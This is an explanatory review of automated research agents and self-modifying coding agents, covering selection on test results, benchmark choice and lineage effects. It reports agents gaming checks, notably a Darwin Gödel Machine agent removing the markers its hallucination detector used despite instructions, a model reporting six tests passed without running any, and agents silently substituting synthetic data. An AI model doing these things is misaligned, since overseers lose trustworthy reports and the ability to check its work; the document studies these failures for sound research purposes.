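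They tested how much a judge can detect without the contract. They wrote eight pairs of small study packages, one sound and one with a planted fault, and gave each package separately to 18 language models. The models flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases. In the other 40 they abstained or gave no usable answer, but they never declared a faulty package clean. Between 16 and 18 models caught each fault that left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal computing budgets for the methods under comparison. Far fewer caught the two faults that consisted of something missing. Two models noticed that a study didn't state how it had split its data, and one noticed that a required results file was absent.

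A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults, but it also had other advantages over the models. For each package, it applied a rule written for the fault in question, while the models didn't know which fault to look for and were told to abstain if information was lacking. Waks and Glocker say the test can't separate the value of the contract from these other advantages. Their logical argument is stronger. If a file is required under one contract and optional under another, two identical packages without that file deserve different verdicts, and no judge who sees only the package can tell them apart.

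Waks and Glocker don't claim in their preprint that agents exploit these gaps. They call that an open empirical question, and they have not tested whether a development loop drifts toward such faults. They also expect any score based on contracts to become a target. An agent that earns points for every claim its contract allows could propose narrow, trivial studies whose contracts are easy to satisfy.

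### Where the comparison with labs weakens

Agents are copied almost exactly, so selection can preserve a habit in them that would fade over a few generations of students. Exact copying also lets developers undo mistakes by restoring an earlier version, which a university cannot do with its labs. For example, a developer who discovers that agents have been hiding failed runs since March can go back to February's version.

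Generations of research agents are also short. A lab may take decades to produce successors, while a scaffold version may last only until the next benchmark run. Decay that would take a scientific field a century could happen within one project, but developers could also find and fix the problem in that time.

Language-model editors differ even more from biological mutation, because they can read the scores and logs and write changes meant to raise the score. The breeder's equation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that variation arises without regard to the score and that all progress comes from choosing among variants. A capable editor can improve every variant before any selection. If the logs show that the judge gives higher scores to confident language, the editor can add it to every variant at once. This is closer to strategy than to selection, though the loop will preserve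 the change in the same way. An editor instructed to look for errors could use the same access to remove the habit.

Boudry and Friederich add that designed systems often change in large leaps, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps. Large leaps may pose a danger that none of the experiments has tested. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, output is lower at intermediate levels of effort than in either the careful or the careless state. With the values used earlier, a lab at effort 7 gains from cutting its effort only if it drops below about 1.3 in one step. If inherited changes in effort have a standard deviation of 1, as in the 2016 model, about six in a billion are cuts that large. With a standard deviation of 5, about one in eight are. An editor that deletes a scaffold's whole checking routine makes a change of the larger kind, so a loop that tries a few dozen such edits could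 easily reach the careless state, where output is higher, and stay there.

This inference depends on a scoring method that accepts false positives, as the journals in the model do. If a program checks every result and rejects the false ones, the deletion will usually lower the score, so the loop will discard the change.

The last difference is that one developer or a small team can change the fitness measure in an afternoon, whereas nobody controls how thousands of hiring committees count papers. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, where breeders' wishes determine which traits spread. They argue against the claim that selection will make AI systems selfish, and their comparison suggests that developers who want rigor can select for it. But breeders can only choose among traits they can observe. As Darwin, whom they quote, wrote, "Man can act only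 on external and visible characters".

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar objection in *Reply to Boudry*, part of a dispute over how dangerous evolvable AI is. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behavior, and behavioral tests are poor at finding rare, catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between such "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings useful, but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. In research, the failures may not be rare. If an agent always reports its best run as typical, developers who read only its reports will still miss the problem.

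The agent can also gain control over the score. In *Organon* (2026), an agent that searches for better programs also revises the rules for choosing which candidates to build on. In one task, some programs officially scored zero only because they broke a rule about importing code, and the agent kept them in consideration for a while based on its own measurements of their speed. In another, it reserved about 18% of its selections for repairing the descendants of failed candidates. Such rules can keep good ideas that a faulty score would discard, but a developer who wants to know what the loop selects for has to inspect the agent's current rules as well as the official benchmark.

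## The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory: choosing which experiment to report

The AI Scientist v2, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners, and Agent Laboratory are research agents that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both run more experiments than they report. A language model makes or guides the choice of which ones to develop further, and it has access to each experiment's results on the test data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much those results affect the choice.

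### Where each system selects

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for good experiments by growing a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. A language model writes the plan and code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, or a second model finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as "buggy".

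The system extends the tree by picking several nodes at once. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks a promising working node and adds a child that refines the parent's code. A language model looks at each node's performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the plots to judge which nodes are promising.

The search has four stages: getting a prototype to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a language-model evaluator chooses the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree. All later experiments build on the chosen code, so this is selection with heredity within a single project.

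*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a system in which language-model agents, with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer, work through three phases of literature review, experimentation and report writing. One tool develops the experiments and another drafts the report. Scores from a language model guide both tools, according to *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the same system. After each experiment, the model scores the run between 0 and 1, and the system tries to improve the highest-scoring run. The AI Scientist's evaluator instead compares all the candidates together and picks the best.

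Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. The test result is then a held-out score, meaning that the test data played no part in developing or choosing the model. If an evaluator sees test results while still choosing among versions, the winner's test score is no longer held out and tends to be too high.

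The size of the overestimate depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test set. Suppose several models each have a true accuracy of 70%. On 1,000 test examples, chance typically shifts measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. On average, the best result will be 1.7 points too high with five models and 3.0 points too high with 30. With 10,000 examples, these overestimates fall to 0.5 and 0.9 points. This is the best-of-100 calculation with fewer candidates, and it assumes that the models' chance errors are independent. Models tested on the same examples share some of these errors, so the real overestimate would be smaller.

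As a partial safeguard, The AI Scientist v2 repeats the winning experiments with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) and reports the average. The repeats remove luck in training, but if they use the same test set, any advantage specific to that set remains.

### Reversing the test results

Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that could not have appeared in any language model's training data. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The research agent must write a program that learns the rule from labeled examples.

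Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from each system and took five candidate experiments from each project. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, with candidate 1 the best and candidate 5 the worst. The researchers then copied each set and reversed the order of the test results by hand, so that candidate 1 had the worst test result and candidate 5 the best. The training and validation results did not change. Each system's own selection step chose ten times from each original set and ten times from each altered set, which gave 200 choices per condition.

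| Rank on training and validation results | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, test results reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

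Reversing the test results made The AI Scientist v2 choose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. In Agent Laboratory, that candidate's share rose from 1% to 10%. Neither change would have occurred if the selection steps had ignored the test results. Agent Laboratory still chose candidate 1 more often than any other, so test results influenced its choices but didn't dominate them. The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 independent trials would be, but the change in The AI Scientist v2 is very large.

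The design also shows that the bias can arise without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues swapped the numbers after the experiments had finished, so the change can only have come from the selection step. The evaluator was asked to name the most promising candidate, and it used the evidence it was given. Even if the model that writes the paper describes the winning experiment accurately, the reported result will still be partly due to luck.

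But the reversed results are artificial. In ordinary projects, validation and test results usually agree, so an evaluator that looks at the test data will mostly choose the same candidate as one that doesn't. The bias matters most when candidates are nearly tied or the test set is small. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much the bias inflated the accuracies in finished papers.

An evaluator could have had a sensible reason to avoid candidate 1 in the altered sets, because good validation results with poor test results can be a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of the data used to develop it. But a researcher who switched candidates for that reason would need fresh test data before reporting the new candidate's accuracy. It is simpler to hide the test results from the evaluator until it has chosen a candidate.

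### Easy benchmarks, replaced data and arbitrary metrics

Luo and colleagues also looked for three other problems. To test whether the systems preferred easy benchmarks, they gave each system 20 datasets, in random order and with random five-letter names, and told it to pick four. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was the best previous accuracy on it, which they set higher for easier datasets. In a second condition, they left out these accuracies.

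When The AI Scientist v2 was given the previous best scores, 47.1% of the datasets it chose were from the easiest of five groups. Without the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even choice. Luo and colleagues stopped each run after the system had proposed an idea, so these percentages describe plans. Only about a third of the ideas named their datasets (350 of 1,000 with the scores and 308 of 1,000 without). Easy datasets have high previous best scores, which are harder to beat, so choosing them would raise a paper's reported accuracy but not necessarily its claimed improvement.

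Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 79.6% when it had no previous scores to look at. It showed no preference for easy datasets, but a list that happened to begin with them would have inflated its results.

Luo and colleagues next tested for peeking, or training on the test data. They mislabeled 20% or 30% of the validation and test examples, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training examples. A program that has learned the true rule perfectly can score only 80% or 70% on the full test set. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had learned the wrong labels from the test data.

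Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times and reached 100% in three of those runs. Luo and colleagues found no peeking in any run. In the runs above the limit, the systems had used only part of the data or had made up new data, which presumably lacked the wrong labels. Agent Laboratory also used synthetic data in one run that stayed below the limit, and wrote in its logs that this would speed up training or prototyping. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist's papers didn't either.

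Such substitutions could spread through a project if the selection step favors high test results. If an experiment on clean synthetic data scores 100% and one on the provided data can't get past 80%, the evaluator may keep the substitution and build the later stages on it. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback encourages these shortcuts, but they did not test this by comparing runs with and without the feedback.

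For the last test, they defined two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colors. They then mislabeled some of the test data so that one measure fell more than the other. A system that picks measures to make its results look good would report the one that fell less.

Neither system selectively reported the more flattering measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering of the two. When the color measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.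 With ten runs for each combination of label errors and listing order, they could have missed a slight tendency to favor the more flattering measure.

### Auditing with and without the logs

A finished paper shows little evidence of selection. Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect by assembling 200 projects for each of the four problems, half with the problem and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, examined each project twice, once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code.

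| Problem | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing useful from the papers. Waks and Glocker argue on logical grounds that a judge who sees only the output must miss some faults, and this experiment suggests that such a judge misses many in practice. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

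The 74% calls for some caution. Two of the problems were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues put them into the code by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Even with all the material, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a problem, about 78% of the auditor's flags would be false alarms, for the same reason that a field with a low base rate has a high false discovery rate.

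All these percentages come from models that are now outdated. Luo and colleagues used each system's default models, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring, with OpenAI's o3-mini for writing The AI Scientist's code. Current models might follow instructions about data more closely or be less likely to accept a suspicious test result. But the scaffold gives the model access to the test results, so a better model would still have to avoid using them. The study also covers only two systems, both working on machine learning.

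### Three papers submitted to a workshop

Sakana's team made a further selection by hand, choosing three papers by The AI Scientist v2 to submit in 2025 to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organizers had consented, and the reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The higher-scoring paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks recombine what they had learned did not work.

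The team withdrew all three papers after the review, as it had agreed in advance, so the organizers never made a final decision on the successful one. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it. Calling the paper "accepted" is therefore shorthand for saying that it passed the reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account in *Nature*, adds that the organizers would in all likelihood have taken it.

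Sakana announced that the team had looked at the generated papers and submitted the three it considered best, taking both quality and diversity into account. According to the technical report by Yamada and colleagues, the team picked three ideas from about 40, ran the whole system several times on each, and chose the best manuscript for each idea by its coherence and scientific quality. No one edited the code, results or text.

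In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues write that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". The preprint version, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, has a supplement that gives the numbers, with many more ideas than in the earlier report.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Passed review |
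|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared with the next paper) | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Label noise and calibration | 25 (shared with the paper above) | 6 | 7 | No |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

The system generated 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups. The team submitted three of the write-ups, and one passed. They discarded ideas that didn't suit the workshop, experiments that crashed or didn't test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length.

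### What an acceptance rate of one in three means

Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering, the same three papers would still have existed, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the system can produce at least one paper that passes review, which the 2025 report gives as the team's aim. The report leaves the success rate to future work. One of the three papers passed, but people had picked those three, and the pass rate for everything the system wrote could be much lower.

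Suppose that 5% of the write-ups were good enough to pass, and that the team could always recognize a good one. The chance of finding at least one would be 71% among 24 write-ups, 30% among seven and 26% among six, so on average 1.3 of the team's three papers would pass. If the team could not tell good write-ups from bad ones, its submissions would pass only as often as any other write-up, and one success in three would suggest that about 33% of all the write-ups were good enough. The workshop result fits both cases. The paper that passed came from the largest pool of write-ups, but three papers are too few to show a pattern.

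This calculation treats the write-ups as independent, but drafts based on the same experiment tend to succeed or fail together, so a large pool is less valuable than it appears. The sample is also small. With one success in three submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 1% to 91%, even before accounting for selection.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. In Scientific American, the information scientist Jodi Schneider, who was not involved, remarked that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a venue. Comparing the system with a student is reasonable, because human researchers also hold back their weaker work. Yamada and colleagues compare the team's role to a professor deciding which students' papers are ready. But the result then reflects both the system and the people who selected its papers, so someone who runs it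 without expert selectors should expect worse results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of the original version of The AI Scientist that found weak literature reviews and frequent failed experiments.

Human selection can favor rigor, since the team checked whether the code ran and implemented the idea, but a serious flaw still got through. The team examined the successful paper's code and found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. The workshop reviewers asked for a better justification of the method and wider experiments, but the 2025 report does not list the overlap among their concerns. The team judged that one of the papers was good enough for the workshop but none for the main conference.

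The effect of choosing the best of a batch is also visible in the team's own scores. An older version of the system, which extends human-written code, produced 37 papers on one topic using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated reviewer gave them an average score of 2.97. The best paper scored 4.0, which Yamada and colleagues consider borderline for a workshop. Anyone who saw only that paper would overestimate the typical one by about one point.

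The *Nature* article also reports that scores from this reviewer rose with newer models and with the number of experiments in the tree. Lu and colleagues interpret the second trend as a sign that more computing improves the research. More experiments give the system more chances to fix mistakes, but they also give its evaluator more test results to choose from. The reviewer is a language model that reads only the finished paper, so its scores can't distinguish better research from a luckier choice of results.

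## The Darwin Gödel Machine: gaming that arises in a line of self-modifying agents

Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which produces a tree of agents. The AI Scientist's search tree, by contrast, consists of experiments, all run by the same scaffold. Each DGM agent after the first is a modified copy of an earlier agent, which rewrote part of its own code to produce it. The agents repair software rather than carry out research, but few other systems make inheritance between scaffold versions so easy to follow.

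The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It changes its own code only if it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores.

### How an agent rewrites itself

The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Only the scaffold evolved, while the language model stayed the same throughout a run (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment).

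Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of agents. An agent that solves a share *α* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

weight = 1 / [1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))] × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. A childless agent that solves half of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four children, it is only about twice as likely. Agents with perfect scores can't become parents, presumably because they leave nothing to improve.

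A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the benchmark's private tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. The resulting child attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive and may later become a parent. In the main experiment, about half of the children passed this check.

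The DGM meets Darwin's three conditions literally. The agents' code varies, higher-scoring agents tend to have more offspring, and a child inherits all of its parent's code except what the edit changed. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive as long as they work, so selection acts mainly on the number of offspring rather than on survival.

### Benchmark gains in 2025

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini when they were tested on Polyglot.

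| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

We would expect a drop like the one from 38.0% to 30.7% after choosing the best of many agents on only 50 tasks, since the winner's score is partly luck. Edits that happened to suit those 50 tasks could also cause it. But the evolved agents also did better on the benchmark that wasn't used to select them, so much of the gain was real. The changes were sensible, such as editing single passages instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

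Results with other language models were less consistent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised it only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The Polyglot gain is too small to be much evidence that the improvements generalize, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both gains as signs that they do.

The archive improved the system's results. A variant that always modified the best agent so far reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that always modified the latest agent reached 23.0%. The best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a similar dip in output keeps careful labs from becoming careless. A loop that keeps low-scoring agents can cross such a dip in either direction, so the archive that helps it find better agents might also help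 it reach careless ones.

### What later systems changed

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two successors of the DGM in an experiment with a small open model, where the starting agent already solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents differently, scoring each agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. At each step, it also chooses whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) uses the same search, but while the DGM bases each edit on one failed task, the MGM can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another line. On the SWE-bench sample, the HGM raised the score to 73.3% and the MGM to 78.3%. On a Polyglot sample, the HGM raised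 it from 50.8% to 77.9% and the MGM to 93.2%.

Liu and colleagues took the agents evolved on Polyglot and tested them on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent scored 16.7%, and the MGM's agent scored 10 points higher. The HGM's agent scored 13.3%, but the sample was small, so the drop could be chance.

Both changes could also affect how gaming spreads. If a habit inflated the scores of all an agent's descendants, the HGM would rate the whole family as promising. In the MGM, an agent can learn from a successful agent in another line, much as laboratories imitate prestigious groups, so a habit could spread between lines that share no recent ancestor. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants, but they did not audit the evolved agents for safety.

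### The missing markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a long history, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. A research agent with the same fault would report experiments it had not run.

To detect this, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log had no hallucinated tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average across the tasks, out of 2.

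The run lasted 150 cycles. The agent labelled node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, which made hallucinations easier to detect. Later versions tried several remedies, including deleting any reported tool call that had not taken place. Deleting these reports doesn't stop the model from inventing tool calls, but it does remove false claims from the output. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe node 96 as a partial solution without gaming.

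Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still hallucinate tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it. Anyone who compared only the scores would have preferred node 114 to node 96.

This is one documented lineage, from a single run scored on three tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the run's other agents gamed the score, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such gaming occurs. Reward hacking fell in the line of research agents described in the next section.

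### Blind or directed variation

Most edits in the DGM are meant to fix a particular failure, unlike biological mutations, which arise without regard to their effects. The edits still often fail, and many left child agents unable to edit code.

It is harder to tell what node 114's edit was for. While modifying themselves, the agents couldn't see the functions that checked for hallucination. The agent knew about the markers because its instructions mentioned them, but it couldn't see how the detector used them. It may have removed the markers to raise its score, or reorganized the log for some other reason and defeated the detector by accident, and the edit and the score would look the same either way.

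Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. This suggests that some agents used what they read about the test to get around it, since hiding the functions should have made no difference if edits were made without regard to the score. The paper gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Gaming still occurred when the functions were hidden, as in node 114, so a loop probably has to guard against both directed and accidental gaming.

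The trick appeared in a single edit, so selection had little to do with its origin. Selection could have spread it, but the DGM's own rule would have happened to prevent that, because node 114's perfect score disqualified it as a parent. If nobody had looked, node 114 would still have counted as the run's best agent.

An agent that removed the markers but scored slightly lower, at 1.67, would have been more dangerous to the line. If the program rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, this agent would have had six times the weight of an honest agent that scored 0.67, and the same weight as node 96, assuming equal numbers of children. Its children would have inherited a log without markers unless a later edit restored the markers. The children could then have hallucinated more often without lowering their scores, because nothing in the loop would have detected the hallucinations.

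### Failures that later versions inherit

The case of node 114 shows how gaming arose and earned a high score, but not how it passed to later versions. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied inheritance directly, using failures other than gaming. They evolved small programs that must obtain permission before each protected action. An edited program might store the permission and request it again only when the user's access token changes. This saves time and passes every test until the service introduces delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The program continues to act after the permission is withdrawn.

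The editing models stayed fixed, so only the programs evolved. Each history began with a correct program, called the founder. Half of the 48 histories used the DGM's own unmodified functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. The other half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. New permission rules and matching tests took effect after the eighth edit.

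When the loop kept using scores from before the change, it still selected an unsafe program after 60 edits in 22 of the 48 histories, and it still selected the same 22 programs after 100 edits. All 22 came from the 24 histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor. Every affected archive also contained a correct program. In one DGM history, a program from the third edit had a recorded score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new tests. The loop kept choosing it through the hundredth edit, although correct programs had existed since the ninth.

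In a parallel set of runs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues recalculated all the scores after 20 edits. In that DGM history, the loop switched to a correct program before anyone wrote new code. Another experiment began with 42 failed programs and varied which version the editor worked on for the next six generations.

| Experiment | Treatment | Unsafe programs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New permission rules, 60 edits | Keep old scores | 22 of 48 |
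| New permission rules, 60 edits | Recalculate scores | 0 of 48 |
| Repair of failed programs | Edit the failed program | 14 of 42 |
| Repair of failed programs | Edit the founder | 1 of 42 |
| Repair of failed programs | Edit the failed program, but run the founder if no version passes | 0 of 42 |

The count of zero unsafe programs with recalculated scores depends on the tests used. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 programs were unsafe when the loop recalculated scores, compared with 25 when it kept the old ones.

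The repair experiment shows that inheriting a failed program's code can make repair harder. Editors that started from the founder received the same information about the failure, without the faulty code. Starting from the founder helped Qwen3 Coder most, one of the three relatively weak editors that produced the figures in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left only one unsafe when it edited the failed programs.

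In a further experiment, editors had to make correct programs run with fewer resources. For the first three generations, the loop used only half of the available tests and selected the passing program that used the fewest resources. In the task that required users' consent, more than 60 of 72 lines became unsafe at some point, whether the editor worked on the current program or the founder. After 12 generations, 48 lines were unsafe when each program inherited its predecessor's code, and 7 when the editor returned to the founder each time. In 60 of the 61 cases where an inheriting line turned unsafe, the new program used fewer resources than the one it replaced.

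That looks like selection for low cost at the expense of safety, but in a smaller follow-up, Qwen3 Coder's programs became unsafe from all six starting points even when the model was told only to make the code clearer and the loop ignored cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs stayed safe under every combination of instructions and ranking. Some of the failures therefore came from the editing model's own tendencies. The same may be true of part of the rise in accuracy in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

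Preventing these failures did not remove the benefits of evolution. Across all four kinds of task, using every test from the start left all 288 final programs correct and cut running costs by an average of 43%, not counting the cost of testing. Returning to an earlier version that passed all current tests worked equally well. Ordinary inheritance with the delayed tests saved 61%, but only 193 programs were correct. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing self-modifications to Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s.

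Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the tests are correct, but the detector that node 114 defeated was flawed. Rescoring node 114 with the same detector would have given 2.0 again, and a rule that returns to versions with passing scores would have accepted it. Editing the founder would have brought the markers back, but the score gave no reason to do so. Recording tool use outside the code that the agent can edit would be a more direct protection.

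## A line of research agents in which reward hacking fell

Reward hacking can become less common even when a loop keeps the highest-scoring agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that spent eight days rewriting a research agent's scaffold. The first agent gamed its score in 55% of cases on a type of task that the loop had never used, and the last agent did so in 32%. An earlier, similar loop, the Darwin Gödel Machine, produced an agent that disabled its own hallucination detector.

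### A public score and a private grade

The system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code, a measurable goal and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code, runs it, reads a public score and tries again until the money runs out. It then submits one version. The agent writes no papers, so its research is narrower than The AI Scientist's.

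In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, including its prompts, its memory and its rules for choosing what to work on next. The language models stay the same (Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one). Each new version works on tasks of three kinds: training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for contest-style optimization problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Its grade is

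*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ(*x*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tasks, *x*ₜ is the solution that agent *a* hands in for task *t*, and *r*ₜ is the score of that solution on private data. Srikanth and colleagues run each task several times and average the results. If the new version's grade beats the best so far, it becomes the version that the outer agent edits next. Otherwise the loop discards it.

The research agent sees only the public score while it works, and the loop selects only on the private grade. An agent that fits its solution to quirks of the public data therefore raises its public score without improving its grade. Its grade may fall, because the agent has used part of its budget on changes that don't carry over. In the earlier example with 100 variants, a private grade would have removed the habit's contribution to the winner's score if the habit raised only the public score.

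A human-engineered agent, which Weco had developed over two years for use in production, did all the rewriting in the main run, although Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement. In a separate test, the researchers gave the rewriting job to an agent from the middle of the run. The two rewriters reached almost the same average grade over three runs each (0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one). The researchers consider the comparison inconclusive.

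### Seven accepted rewrites

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-engineered agent. Some of that rise may be luck, so Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. AIDE₀ is the first agent, and AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85.

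| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
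| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

Higher numbers are better, and the ranges show one standard error. Both evolved agents clearly improved on AIDE₀. The weather result is the most surprising, since none of the selection tasks involved forecasting or physics. In all three attempts, the evolved agents made the same kind of change to the forecasting model, while AIDE₀ found a comparable one at most once. On FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅ and the human-engineered agent are effectively tied.

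AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution and puts the whole history of the run into each prompt. AIDE₈₅ divides its attempts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Every five steps, it continues its best solution under a different strategy. It also works from short summaries. On two of the benchmarks, these made its prompts about 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s by the end of a typical run.

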